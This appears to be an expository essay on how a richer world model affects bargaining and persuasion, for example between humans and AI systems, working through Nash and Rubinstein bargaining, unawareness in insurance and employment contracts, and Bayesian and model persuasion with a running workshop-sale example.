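# How a Richer Model of the World Affects Bargaining and Persuasion Between Humans and AI Systems

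## Bargaining, persuasion and differences in what the parties can model

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from a deal settle its terms. Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes. People do both at once. For example, a seller who haggles over a price also argues about what the goods are worth. Economists have written about bargaining since the nineteenth century. Game theorists, who study situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, took it up in the 1940s. Much of the standard theory assumes that the two sides understand their situation equally well.

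The parties to a negotiation or an argument often differ in what they can model. One may foresee events the other has never considered, explain the same evidence more convincingly, or guess better what the other will accept. Such a party has a richer world model, meaning that it can represent more about which events are possible, how likely they are, what causes what, and how other people will act. The gap may be wide when one party is an AI system such as a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from a very large body of text and can negotiate or argue in ordinary language. Which side the gap favours is less obvious than it seems.

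### How two parties divide a surplus

Suppose a workshop is worth 100 to its owner and 140 to a buyer. If they fail to agree, the owner keeps the workshop and the buyer keeps his money. This outcome is called the disagreement point. The owner would accept no less than 100, and the buyer would pay no more than 140. These limits are their reservation values. At any price in between, both are better off, and their gains add up to 40, which is called the surplus. The price determines only how they divide the surplus. At 120, each gains 20.

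For years economists used a vague "bargaining ability" to explain why parties settle on one price, such as 120, rather than another, such as 105 or 135, according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) replaced this with the definite rule that the parties will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. For the workshop at price *p*, the product is (*p* − 100) × (140 − *p*). It is 10 × 30 = 300 at a price of 110, 30 × 10 = 300 at 130, and at most 20 × 20 = 400, at 120.

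Nash derived the product rule from four conditions. No other available deal can be better for both parties than the chosen one. If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen does not change the result, and neither does changing the units in which either party's satisfaction is measured. Where the parties can pay each other in money, and value it in proportion to its amount, the rule gives each the same profit. Without money, their gains can differ. In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter small goods such as a book, a ball, a pen and a knife, and the trade with the highest product gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each on his own scale.

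The rule doesn't describe how the parties reach the deal. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modeled a procedure in which they take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal. A gain one round from now is worth *d* times the same gain today, where *d* is called the discount factor and is higher for more patient parties. Call the first proposer's share of the surplus *x*. The other party can refuse, wait a round and become the proposer. It would then get the same share *x*, which is worth only *dx* today. The first proposer therefore has to leave the other party *dx* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, or *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

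With *d* = 0.9, the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 52.6 per cent, of the surplus. If the owner opens, she asks for about 121.05 and the buyer accepts at once. If the buyer opens, the price is about 118.95. The advantage of going first shrinks as delay matters less. At *d* = 0.99, an owner who opens gets about 120.10. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks will break down.

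### What moves the price when both sides know everything

In these models five things can move the price away from 120. The order of offers is one. Patience matters a good deal more: if the owner's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's 0.8, an owner who opens gets about 128.57, and if the two factors change places she gets about 114.29. Attitude to risk works in a similar way. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, builds a model in which toughness wins a larger share but makes breakdown likelier, and the more risk-averse party ends up with less. (The rule has exceptions where the deal is itself a gamble that could leave a party worse off than no deal.)

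Outside options, the opportunities a party could take up by leaving the negotiation, have a less intuitive effect. Suppose the buyer could gain 10 by buying a different workshop. In the alternating-offers model with *d* = 0.9, this changes nothing, because he already gets about 19 from the present owner. If the other workshop would bring him a gain of 25, the owner has to match it, and the price falls to 115. An outside option sets a minimum for a party's gain and otherwise has no effect. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this prediction against the older practice of treating outside options as the disagreement point, and the prediction performed well in comparison.

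What a party has without a deal (its disagreement payoff), such as the owner's continued use of her workshop, affects the outcome at every level. According to Anbarci and Feltovich's *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), the common theories agree that one more unit of disagreement payoff should raise a party's result by half a unit. If the workshop were worth 110 to the owner, the equal-split price would be 125. People respond less than these theories predict. In the paper's experiment, subjects earned their disagreement payoffs at a repetitive task and then divided a known sum of money. Many did not use a strong position because they were drawn to a 50–50 split. They used it more or less fully only when they could exchange proposals freely until a deadline and one party's disagreement payoff exceeded half the sum, so that an equal split would have cost that party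 money.

Superior understanding is not among these influences on the price because the theory assumes that both parties already have all the understanding they need. Nash assumed that the two parties "are equal in bargaining skill" and that each fully knows the other's tastes. In their survey, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also assume equal skill, and they set aside as psychological the question of how bargainers work out which deals are jointly feasible. The theory therefore gives no evidence that understanding is useless.

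Experiments suggest that the omission is serious. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews a series that Alvin Roth and his collaborators ran around 1980. Pairs of subjects divided 100 lottery tickets, and each subject's share of the tickets was his chance of winning his own prize. The prize was typically $5 for one member of the pair and $20 for the other. In theory the prizes are irrelevant and the tickets should be split 50–50. When each subject knew only his own prize, almost all pairs agreed on that split. When both knew both prizes, the average agreement moved about halfway towards equal expected winnings, which would have given the $5 subject 80 tickets. In a further experiment, the result depended largely on whether the $5 subject knew both prizes. When only the $20 subject knew them, he usually kept quiet. Many of the $5 subjects suspected unfair treatment but still settled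 for half.

### Where understanding enters

A richer world model can make a difference at three points in the workshop sale.

Persuasion can change what a party believes its disagreement point is. Suppose the buyer convinces the owner that a new bypass will take away her passing trade, so that keeping the workshop is worth only 90 to her. The equal-split price then drops from 120 to 115. Based on Anbarci and Feltovich's evidence, the actual price would probably also fall, but by less.

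A richer model of the world can change how large a party thinks the surplus is. If a workshop is worth 100 to its owner and she thinks it is worth 140 to the buyer, a price of 120 looks to her like an even split. But if the buyer sees that he could rent out the upper floor, the workshop may be worth 160 to him, so at 120 he would gain 40 and she would gain 20. If she knew this, she would put the surplus at 60 and the equal-split price at 130.

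Finally, a richer model affects which terms a party thinks of proposing. The buyer might offer 115 now and a further 20 if the council ever permits flats on the site. This is a contingent term, a clause whose payment depends on what happens later, and only someone who has thought of flats can propose it. *Partial Awareness* (2018) formalizes this condition by requiring that a contract spell out the events it depends on and that both parties be aware of everything in it. Reading the clause presumably makes the owner aware of the flats, so the buyer may prefer to say nothing. The insurer in a 2012 model by Filiz-Ozbay, reviewed in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024), has the same preference.

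### Four ways in which one party can know more

Differences in understanding come in several forms, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

- Private information: the owner knows whether the roof leaks, and the buyer knows only that it might.
- Unawareness: the buyer knows that a railway company may want the yard, and such a thing has never crossed the owner's mind.
- A better interpretation of shared evidence: both have read the same three years of accounts, and the buyer has the more convincing explanation of why orders fell.
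- A better counterparty model: the buyer can tell from the owner's replies that she would take 105 today rather than go on talking.

When one party has private information, the other at least knows what to ask. If a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the workshop has a leak, which would cost 20 to repair, he can value the workshop at 130 instead of 140, hire a surveyor, or demand a guarantee.

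The owner who has never thought of the railway can do none of this. She assigns the possibility no probability, not even a low one, so she has no estimate to adjust and no question to ask. She is somewhat better off if she has awareness of unawareness, meaning that she suspects there are relevant possibilities she cannot name. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) compares two people who are invited to join a procedure that pays participants for raising others' awareness. One is unaware of her own unawareness and happily signs up. The other has the same interests but suspects she is missing something, and she may hesitate because she expects to have to pay for whatever the others bring up. The owner could learn such suspicion from experience, but she still would not have thought of the railway.

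The buyer's advantage is his explanation of the accounts. The owner already has every figure that the buyer has, so a rule requiring the buyer to reveal all relevant facts would leave that advantage intact. Economists call it model persuasion when someone tries to change another person's beliefs by offering a new interpretation of evidence that person already has.

A counterparty model is a party's beliefs about what the other side wants, knows and will do. It need not include anything about the workshop. Its value depends on how firmly the situation fixes the price. In Rubinstein's procedure with full information it adds nothing, since each side can already work out exactly what the other will accept. Ordinary haggling fixes the price less firmly. Crawford models it as a game in which both parties make a final demand and get it if the two demands are compatible. Any price from 100 to 140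 can then be stable. If the owner is sure that the buyer will insist on 105, she does best to accept 105, and if he is sure that she will insist on 135, he does best to pay it. Beliefs about the other party therefore become the main influence on the outcome. Errors in those beliefs can also leave both parties worse off. In the lottery-ticket experiments, between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree and left with nothing, although any division would have been better for both.

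### Changing the terms and changing the beliefs

Bargaining changes the terms of an offer, while persuasion changes the other party's beliefs. A buyer who raises an offer for a workshop from 115 to 118 is bargaining, and one who keeps the offer the same but convinces the owner that her trade is dying is using persuasion. Persuasion can also change the price a party would accept, because that price, called the reservation value, depends on the party's beliefs.

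Suppose keeping the workshop is worth 120 to the owner if orders recover and 60 if they do not, and she puts the chance of recovery at two in three. Her reservation value is the expected value of keeping it, 2/3 × 120 + 1/3 × 60 = 100. The buyer goes through the accounts with her and argues that her customers have moved to a cheaper supplier for good. She lowers her estimate of the chance of recovery to one in three. Her reservation value falls to 1/3 × 120 + 2/3 × 60 = 80, and the equal-split price falls from 120 to 110.

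Whether he has harmed her depends on whether he is right. If her first estimate was correct, the surplus is still 40, and she now gets 10 of it and he gets 30. If his explanation is correct, the workshop was worth only 80 to her, and at a price of 110 they both gain 30. The conversation could look the same in both cases. Persuasion can also go too far and prevent a deal. If a friend had convinced her that the workshop was worth 150 to her, no price would have suited both parties, and they would have lost the whole surplus.

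Threats involve both bargaining and persuasion. The buyer's threat to open a rival workshop next door is a bargaining move because the new workshop would reduce what the owner has if they do not agree. But Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that people can dismiss a threat as bluster unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. The threat's effect on the owner therefore also depends on whether she believes that opening the workshop would be in the buyer's interest.

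Persuasion also happens where nobody is dividing a surplus, as when someone argues for a vote or a donation. Success there is evidence that a speaker can change people's beliefs, but weaker evidence that the speaker could negotiate a better price by doing so, because a listener with something to sell has a reason to be on guard.

### Three views of the richer model

One view is that the party who foresees more gets a larger share, because it can influence the other's beliefs about the disagreement point and the surplus and can choose which possibilities to mention. On this view, a human should get a smaller share when bargaining with a more knowledgeable AI system than with an equally informed person, and that share should shrink as the system's knowledge grows.

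Another view is that the party who knows less can protect itself, for instance by refusing terms it cannot check, and can sometimes gain from its limits. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2025) describes a bargainer who cannot track the stage of the talks and can therefore credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum. If this view is right, a human with such protections will do about as well as the AI system on price, and the gap in knowledge will instead cause delays and refused offers.

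The remaining view is that better knowledge mainly improves deals, because it uncovers terms that neither side would otherwise have found and resolves the uncertainty that can make parties with private information miss a worthwhile sale. On this view, a human should gain more from bargaining with a more knowledgeable AI system than with a person as uninformed as they are, even if the system keeps most of the value it adds.

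## The view that the party who foresees more takes more

Suppose the buyer of the workshop has heard that a railway company is looking for land nearby. He puts the chance that the company will want the workshop's yard at 0.3, which would make the workshop worth 100 more to whoever owns it. The owner has never thought of a railway, so she still goes by the earlier values of 100 and 140 and accepts the even-split price of 120.

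On average the railway adds 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the workshop is really worth 130 to the owner and 170 to the buyer. The surplus is still 40, and an even split would have set the price at 150. At a price of 120, the buyer gains 50 and the owner loses 10 compared with keeping the workshop.

This cannot happen in the standard bargaining models, because a party that is free to refuse never ends up with less than its disagreement payoff. The owner can refuse too, but this does not protect her, because she compares the price with 100 when she should compare it with 130.

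How badly she does depends on who would profit from the railway and how likely it is. If the company would deal only with the buyer, the workshop would be worth 100 to her and 170 to him. At 120 she would gain 20, which is less than the 35 she would get from an even split but better than no deal. In the original example she loses because she sells a chance that she would otherwise have kept. Because she expects to gain 20 from the sale, it harms her only if the unforeseen chance she gives up is worth more than that. If the probability of a railway were 0.1, she would still come out 10 ahead.

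Economists have built several models in which outcomes like this occur when both sides behave sensibly. The party who foresees less calculates correctly, but from an incomplete picture.

### A smaller space of possibilities

The usual model of uncertainty has a single list of possible states of the world. Everyone knows the list, and people differ only in what they know about which state is true. Dekel and colleagues proved in 1998 that such a model allows unawareness only in a trivial sense, as *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster, 2012) notes. Later models give each person a separate list, or state space, and a poorer space lacks distinctions that a richer one makes.

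Take the earlier example in which the workshop's value to the owner depends on whether orders recover. If the railway's plans have nothing to do with the orders, the buyer reasons in a space of four states:

| State | Probability | Value of the workshop to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Orders recover, railway comes | 20.0% | 220 |
| Orders recover, no railway | 46.7% | 120 |
| Orders do not recover, railway comes | 10.0% | 160 |
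| Orders do not recover, no railway | 23.3% | 60 |

The average value is 130. The owner's space has only two states, "orders recover" and "orders do not recover". Removing the railway from each of the buyer's states leaves one of hers. Economists call this a projection. Her probability of recovery, 66.7%, is the sum of the buyer's first two probabilities, so she is right about everything she considers.

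Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, apply the same operation to a contractor who correctly prices two items at 23 and 41 and so bids 64. A third item that he has not thought of might cost him 16, for a total of 80, or 15, for a total of 79. Crossing out the third item reduces either total to 64.

The owner's values of 120 and 60 are correct only if no railway comes. In Auster's terms, she has made an implicit assumption without knowing it.

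The poorer space also keeps her from wondering whether the buyer knows of a railway, so she learns nothing from his silence. When people know what a seller could have disclosed, they can draw conclusions from silence. If a used-car dealer won't give a car's mileage, customers assume the worst, so dealers with low-mileage cars disclose it, then those with the next lowest, until nearly all of them do. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, cite earlier work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showing that this chain breaks down if the listener may be unaware of the matter.

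### Why unawareness differs from a probability of zero

An owner who had considered the railway and given it a probability of zero would also sell at 120. Suppose someone then told her that "a railway company may or may not want the yard". This is true whatever happens, so it contains no information and gives her no reason to change her mind. But an owner who had never thought of the railway would now have to give it some probability, and would probably raise her price.

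Filiz-Ozbay (2011), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, makes the point with an insurance customer who knows about a small damage but has never thought of a large one. If she is certain that the small damage will occur and that it will be 100, she will pay 100 for a policy that covers it. If the insurer shows her a policy that covers both damages, she will pay more, because she now worries about the large one too. A customer who had given the large damage a probability of zero would pay at most 100 for either policy.

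Filiz-Ozbay argues that the second policy could not simply have taught this customer that the large damage is more likely than she thought. The first policy would not have satisfied her at that price unless she had been completely certain that such damage was impossible, and new evidence cannot change a belief held with complete certainty.

Theorists usually assume that someone who learns of a new possibility keeps the relative odds of the old ones, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism. The workshop's owner would still think recovery twice as likely as the alternative. The rule does not determine how likely she should think the railway is, so she has to work that out from whatever she can observe, including the buyer's choice to mention it.

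### An insurer that chooses what to list

In Filiz-Ozbay's main model, a single insurer knows every kind of damage that can happen to a good and how likely each one is. The customer knows only some of them and believes there are no others. The insurer offers a contract that lists certain damages, sets a payment for each and charges a premium. Reading the contract makes her aware of every damage it lists but does not tell her how likely the new ones are.

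In the model, she must then keep the same relative odds among the damages she already knew and give every new damage a nonzero probability. Where possible, her beliefs must also imply that the insurer expects to at least break even, since otherwise he would not have made the offer.

Under these assumptions there is always an equilibrium in which the insurer mentions nothing new. He covers the customer fully against the damages she foresees and charges the most she will pay. In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, a good worth 1,000 will suffer damage of 100 with probability 0.99 or 900 with probability 0.01. The customer has thought only of the smaller damage, so she believes it is certain and pays 100 for full cover against it. The insurer earns 1 on average.

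If the smaller damage occurs, she has paid 100 and gets 100 back, so the policy has made no difference. If the larger one occurs, she gets nothing back and is left with 0. She would have had 100 without insurance, so like the workshop's owner, she would have done better with no deal. She would not have taken a clause excluding everything not listed as a warning, because as far as she can see, the contract lists everything.

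The insurer's average profit is as small as 1 only because the model excludes policies that pay out more than the damage. Without this limit, he could add 1,000 to both the premium and the payment. The customer would not object, since she is sure of getting the money back. He would gain another 10 on average, because in one case in a hundred he keeps the premium and pays nothing, and he could keep raising both figures indefinitely.

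The insurer can also profit by disclosing a risk. Filiz-Ozbay constructs another equilibrium for the same example, in which the insurer mentions the damage of 900 and the customer concludes that its probability is 0.99. She pays a premium of almost 896, and he earns about 788. But she cannot explain why he mentioned the damage, because under her belief he earns about 4 from this policy and could have earned 99 by keeping quiet.

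Filiz-Ozbay therefore adds the condition that the contract must be the insurer's best choice according to the customer's own beliefs. An equilibrium that leaves the customer unaware always meets this condition. In some cases no contract that lists every damage can meet it, because the customer would have to think the new damage likely enough to want cover but unlikely enough that the insurer had a reason to mention it. The theorem shows that silence is always a possible outcome, but it doesn't show that insurers will always be silent.

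It also relies on the insurer knowing exactly what the customer has overlooked. The workshop's buyer needs the same knowledge about the owner. If she had thought of the railway, she would reject 120, so he has to be right about what she has overlooked as well as about the railway.

The outcome changes when several equally aware insurers compete. In one equilibrium, they all list every damage and charge only the expected cost, which in the example is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 900 = 108. Filiz-Ozbay also proves that if the customer has overlooked a large enough damage, she learns something new in every symmetric equilibrium. If all the insurers kept quiet, competition over premiums would leave them with no profit. Any one of them could then win the customer by naming the large damage and offering to cover it.

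Competition would also help the workshop's owner. Two buyers who both foresaw the railway would bid the price up towards 170, and she would benefit even if she never learned why. If only the first buyer foresaw it, the second would drop out at 140, and the owner would gain 10 and the first buyer 30. Most of the protection she gets from competition therefore depends on the second buyer knowing about the railway.

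### When the better-informed party has a reason to speak

Unlike an insurer, who needs only the customer's agreement, an employer also needs the employee's effort, and this can make it worth telling the employee about something he has overlooked. In Auster's example, the owner of a firm wants to hire a manager. The owner knows that one of the firm's products may turn out to harm consumers, which would lead to a recall and legal claims, but the manager has never considered this possibility.

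If the owner can observe how hard the manager works, the owner reveals nothing. Suppose the manager will take the job for 100 and doesn't foresee a recall, which has a 0.1 chance of happening. The owner promises 100 in every outcome the manager foresees and writes the contract so that any other outcome pays nothing. The manager expects 100 but gets 90 on average, so he too has accepted less than he would have required had he known about the recall.

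An employer usually cannot observe effort, so it has to reward results that effort makes more likely. If hard work reduces the chance of a recall, a recall is evidence that the manager has been careless. The owner can use the possibility of a recall as an incentive only if the manager knows about it. But once the manager knows, he takes it into account when deciding whether to accept the job, and the owner can no longer save money on his pay.

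Auster proves that mentioning an event is worthwhile if its probability under high effort is low enough. An example is a recall that a careful manager would almost always prevent and a careless one often would not. Mentioning it costs the owner little, because it will rarely affect a careful manager's pay, and it lets the owner give the manager a strong incentive to be careful. If a recall is equally likely whatever the manager does, it is no evidence of effort, so the owner gains nothing by mentioning it and keeps quiet.

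The proof assumes that the events are independent for a given level of effort, and that each combination of events produces a different level of output. Without the second assumption, disclosure can improve or worsen incentives. An owner who is content with low effort has no reason to disclose anything.

Reading the contract carefully may not help the manager. In Auster's model, a manager who uses everything he knows to work out which contract would be best for the owner arrives at the one he was offered, provided that by his own estimate the owner makes no loss and is right to want high effort. He therefore has no reason to be suspicious. As in the insurance model, competition can lead employers to reveal the facts the manager is missing. When the manager must be able to make sense of each offer, full disclosure is the only symmetric outcome if enough employers compete.

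*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) studies an investor who decides which projects a financial expert may choose from. The expert's preferred project always differs from hers by a fixed amount. If the range of circumstances she already has in mind is at least twice this amount, measured on the same scale, he tells her about all the others. If the range is narrower, he may tell her about only some of them or none. An investor who is aware of fewer circumstances tends to permit more projects, so the expert has more to gain from keeping her unaware.

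The investor permits more because she sees no point in forbidding projects she thinks the expert would never choose, though he might well choose them in circumstances she has not thought of. The result depends heavily on this permissiveness. Lei and Zhao find that if she allows only the projects she expects him to use, he reveals everything as long as the gap between the two parties' preferred projects is less than about a third of the range of circumstances. Rules about what the better-informed party may do can therefore matter as much as the difference in awareness.

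### When the contractor knows more than the customer

In the insurance and employment models, the party who foresees more writes the contract, but in Francetich and Schipper's model the customer writes it and the contractor knows more about what the work could cost. Before the customer makes an offer, the contractor can tell her about levels of cost she has not considered. She then learns that a contractor might have such a cost, but not what his own cost is.

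In the paper's main example, a unit of work costs the contractor just under 1, 2 or 3, and the customer has thought only of the first two levels. A contractor with the highest cost has to tell her about the third, because he would lose money on every contract she would otherwise offer. Contractors with lower costs also gain from telling her. She cannot see a contractor's costs, so she has to pay the lower-cost ones extra to keep them from taking a contract meant for a higher-cost one. Once she allows for the third level, she has to pay them more. If the contract meant for the highest-cost contractor covers 5 units, and she still thinks all three costs are possible, each lower-cost contractor earns 5 more than before.

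With more than three levels of cost, contractors with lower costs may prefer not to tell the customer about high costs she has overlooked. If they told her, she might conclude that she is probably facing a high-cost contractor and stop offering a contract suited to a low-cost one. Contractors who have those high costs still have a reason to tell her.

If the customer has instead overlooked the possibility of low costs, no contractor tells her, whatever his own cost. Telling her would make every contractor look expensive by comparison. A contractor whose cost is that low also earns more from the contract she offers when she doesn't know such costs exist.

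The argument requires a lot of reasoning from both sides. In the three-cost example, the parties must go through five rounds of predicting each other's choices before disclosure is every contractor's best choice. Real customers who stop reasoning sooner might draw the wrong conclusion from a disclosure, and then some contractors would do better to say nothing. Francetich and Schipper suggest that their round-by-round predictions could be useful for future experiments.

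### Why mentioning a possibility gives the advantage away

In these models, parties decide what to mention based on how it would affect the terms. A contractor brings up hidden costs but not cheaper methods. The workshop's buyer would gladly mention a possible flood, which would lower the owner's reservation value, but not the railway, which would raise it. Auster finds the same pattern when the agent himself owns the project's results. The principal benefits from telling him about dangers to the project, because knowing about them makes refusing the contract less attractive.

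*Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* applies this to a seller who chooses what to tell bidders before an auction. If she chooses optimally, any feature she hides from all bidders has a negative expected value, so the winner pays more on average than he would with full knowledge. She can also profit from telling only some bidders about an attractive feature. The others overestimate their chance of winning and underestimate the price they would pay, so they will pay too much to enter the auction.

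The buyer of the workshop has an advantage because he is free not to mention the railway. He cannot easily sell this knowledge to the owner, since he would have to explain it first, and then she would have no need to pay. If he mentions the railway and she agrees that its chance is 0.3, the even-split price rises to 150 and his gain falls from 50 to 20. If she puts the chance at 0.5, the even-split price by her estimate is 170, and he gains nothing. If she puts it at 0.8, she will want at least 180, which is more than the workshop is worth to him, and the sale fails.

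Tirole (2009), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, models this difficulty with parties who are "aware that they are unaware". A buyer and a seller have a standard design for some good and know that it may be the wrong one. Before they sign, each can put effort into looking for problems. Anyone who describes the better design reveals that it is needed, and so cannot charge for the idea.

Suppose the good costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to the buyer if the design is right. With the wrong design it is worth 70, and the seller can convert it to the right design after delivery at a cost of 10. After whatever thinking they have done, both sides put the chance of a wrong design at 0.2, and they always split gains equally. If they knew the design was right, the price would be 80. In Tirole's model it is 77, because the buyer gets a discount of 3 for the risk that he will have to pay for a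 conversion later. If he does, the conversion creates a net gain of 20, and the seller takes half.

A buyer who finds the fault before signing will mention it, because he then pays 80 for the right design and gains 20, rather than the 3 he would gain by keeping quiet. A seller who finds it will keep quiet, because she then gains 27 (17 from the sale and 10 from the conversion) rather than 20. Tirole concludes that parties tend to look for problems that would hurt them.

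Foresight can therefore be an advantage even when the other side knows that it may be missing something. But the discount limits the harm to the other side. If neither side has found a fault, each gains 19 on average, and a buyer still gains 3 when the seller has hidden a fault from him. The workshop's owner received no discount because she did not know there was any risk.

Tirole also accounts for the effort that foresight takes. If conversion after delivery were free, finding the fault early would only change who got the money, so for the two parties together any effort spent on it would be wasted. If conversion is expensive, finding the fault early avoids that expense, but the parties may put too little effort into it because whoever does the thinking has to share the benefit.

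Being known for its foresight can therefore help or hurt a party. A buyer who is good at finding faults is a more attractive customer, since fewer of his orders will need converting. But a seller who knows this about him will give him a smaller discount, because she expects him to have found any fault already. According to Tirole, the buyer does best if he is good at finding faults and the seller does not realise it.

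## The view that a better explanation persuades even when the facts are shared

The workshop's buyer profits from knowing about the railway only while he keeps it secret, but he has to tell the owner his explanation of her accounts for it to help him. That explanation can lower her reservation value even though she has already seen every figure.

Most economic theories of persuasion assume that the listener already knows what every piece of evidence means, so a persuader can influence her only by choosing which evidence she gets.

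### A listener who already knows what the evidence means

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor and a judge who both put the chance that a defendant is guilty at 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict and will convict if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result.

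Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always found the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a less accurate one, which points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and in three out of seven cases when he is innocent. It then points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the defendants it points to are guilty. A 50% chance of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

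Even so, he has not harmed her. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70% of the time. With the investigation, she correctly convicts the 30% who are guilty and acquits the 40% who are innocent and cleared by it, so she is still right 70% of the time. She can't do worse than this on average, because she knows how often the report is wrong and can ignore it. She acts on it only when the correct odds favour doing so.

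Her belief rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in 60% of cases and falls to 0 in the other 40%, and the average is still 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging is the only limit that rational updating puts on the persuader. He can choose how her beliefs spread out, but he can't change their average. If the workshop's buyer paid for a market survey and the owner knew how he had designed it, some results would lower her estimate of her trade and others would have to raise it.

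Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that a persuader in this position has two separate advantages. He has information that the listener lacks, and he proposes first, so she can only accept his way of reporting or ignore him. In a repeated relationship she could make demands of her own. For example, the judge could announce that she will acquit everyone unless the investigation always finds the truth. She would lose nothing by carrying out this threat, since she is right 70% of the time either way, and a prosecutor who believed her would rather win 30% of his cases than none.

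According to Lin and colleagues, most of the persuader's leverage comes from proposing first. They expect listeners to bargain over what they are told if the listeners know what the persuader wants and he cannot commit to his first offer. To test the idea, they had two language models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, work out the equilibria. This checks the reasoning but provides little evidence of how people would behave.

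### Adopting the explanation that fits best

Unlike the judge, who knows what each test result means, the workshop's owner may not know what to make of a fall in orders. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) presents a theory in which the persuader supplies that meaning. He cannot add to the evidence or change it, but he can offer an interpretation, which is a claim about how likely the evidence would be in each situation the listener might be in. For example, he might tell the owner that orders drop like this in every dying business and in hardly any healthy one.

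The listener starts with a prior belief about her situation and usually has a default interpretation of her own. She works out how probable the evidence would be under each interpretation she has heard, given her prior. This probability is the fit. With two possible situations, A and B, it is

fit = prior of A × probability of the evidence in A + prior of B × probability of the evidence in B.

The listener adopts the interpretation that fits best, or the persuader's if there is a tie, and then updates her belief by the ordinary rules of probability.

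The listener can judge explanations but cannot invent them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare her to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but could not have written it. She has no prior opinion about which interpretations are plausible, and she makes no allowance for the persuader's motives or for the fact that he chose his explanation after seeing the evidence. The last two assumptions are the most open to doubt.

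### How far an explanation can move a belief

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her orders will never recover. She attributes the recent fall to bad luck that would occur a quarter of the time whether or not orders were going to recover. The fit of her default interpretation is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the accounts leave her belief at 0.2.

The buyer would like to tell her that only a dying business could have such accounts. If she believed this, she would be certain of the decline. But she would reject it, because its fit is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, which is lower than the fit of her own explanation. She thinks dying businesses are rare, so a story in which only they could produce these accounts makes the accounts too surprising.

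He does better to concede that one healthy business in sixteen has such accounts. The fit of his interpretation is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25, which equals the fit of hers, so she adopts his. Her belief in permanent decline becomes 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

He cannot raise it any further. By Bayes's rule, her new belief in a situation is

prior × probability of the evidence in that situation ÷ fit of the interpretation she adopts.

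The probability in the middle is at most 1, so her new belief in any situation is at most her prior belief in it divided by the fit of the interpretation she adopts. That interpretation must fit at least as well as her default, so her new belief can never exceed her prior belief divided by the fit of the default.

With the workshop's earlier values, her reservation value drops from 108 to 72 and the equal-split price from 124 to 106, so the buyer gains 18 without telling her any new facts.

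The bound can also rule out a sale altogether. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an investor, Pat, who thinks 20% of managed funds are good and will buy one only if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. One fund had high returns last year. By Pat's own interpretation, good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25%, so the fit is 0.35 and he thinks the fund is 43% likely to be good. A broker can raise this to 0.2/0.35, or 57%, and Pat will buy. If he thought only 10% of funds were good, the broker could raise his estimate to at most 33%, and he would not buy.

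A persuader can change a listener's beliefs more when the listener finds the evidence strange. If the fund's returns were so high that they had only a 7% probability under Pat's interpretation, the broker could convince him that they proved the fund was good. Likewise, the workshop's owner is most vulnerable to an explanation when her accounts puzzle her.

### Why the true explanation can lose

A listener who has heard the true explanation may still prefer another one. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and her next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether her sixth will succeed. Before seeing her record, he considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. In truth, the same rate applies to all her companies. The record then has a fit of 1.7%, and he should give the sixth company a 57% chance of success.

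Suppose someone tells the investor that the founder changed after her second failure, so only her last three companies matter. This story's fit is 8.3%, about five times as high, and it implies an 80% chance of success. If the investor is open to any interpretation, a persuader can convince him that the chance is 99%.

The true explanation is less persuasive because it attributes much of the record to luck, which makes the exact sequence of outcomes improbable. A persuader who has seen the sequence can choose a story in which it had to happen more or less as it did. The persuader's advantage is therefore greatest where outcomes are most random, as in financial markets.

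More evidence doesn't necessarily help the listener either. Clear evidence limits the persuader, and enough of it leaves him no room to mislead. But as ambiguous evidence accumulates, all of the listener's existing interpretations fit it less well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough ambiguous evidence, the persuader can induce any belief that the clear evidence does not rule out. A signed five-year order would protect the workshop's owner, but another ten years of patchy accounts might help the buyer.

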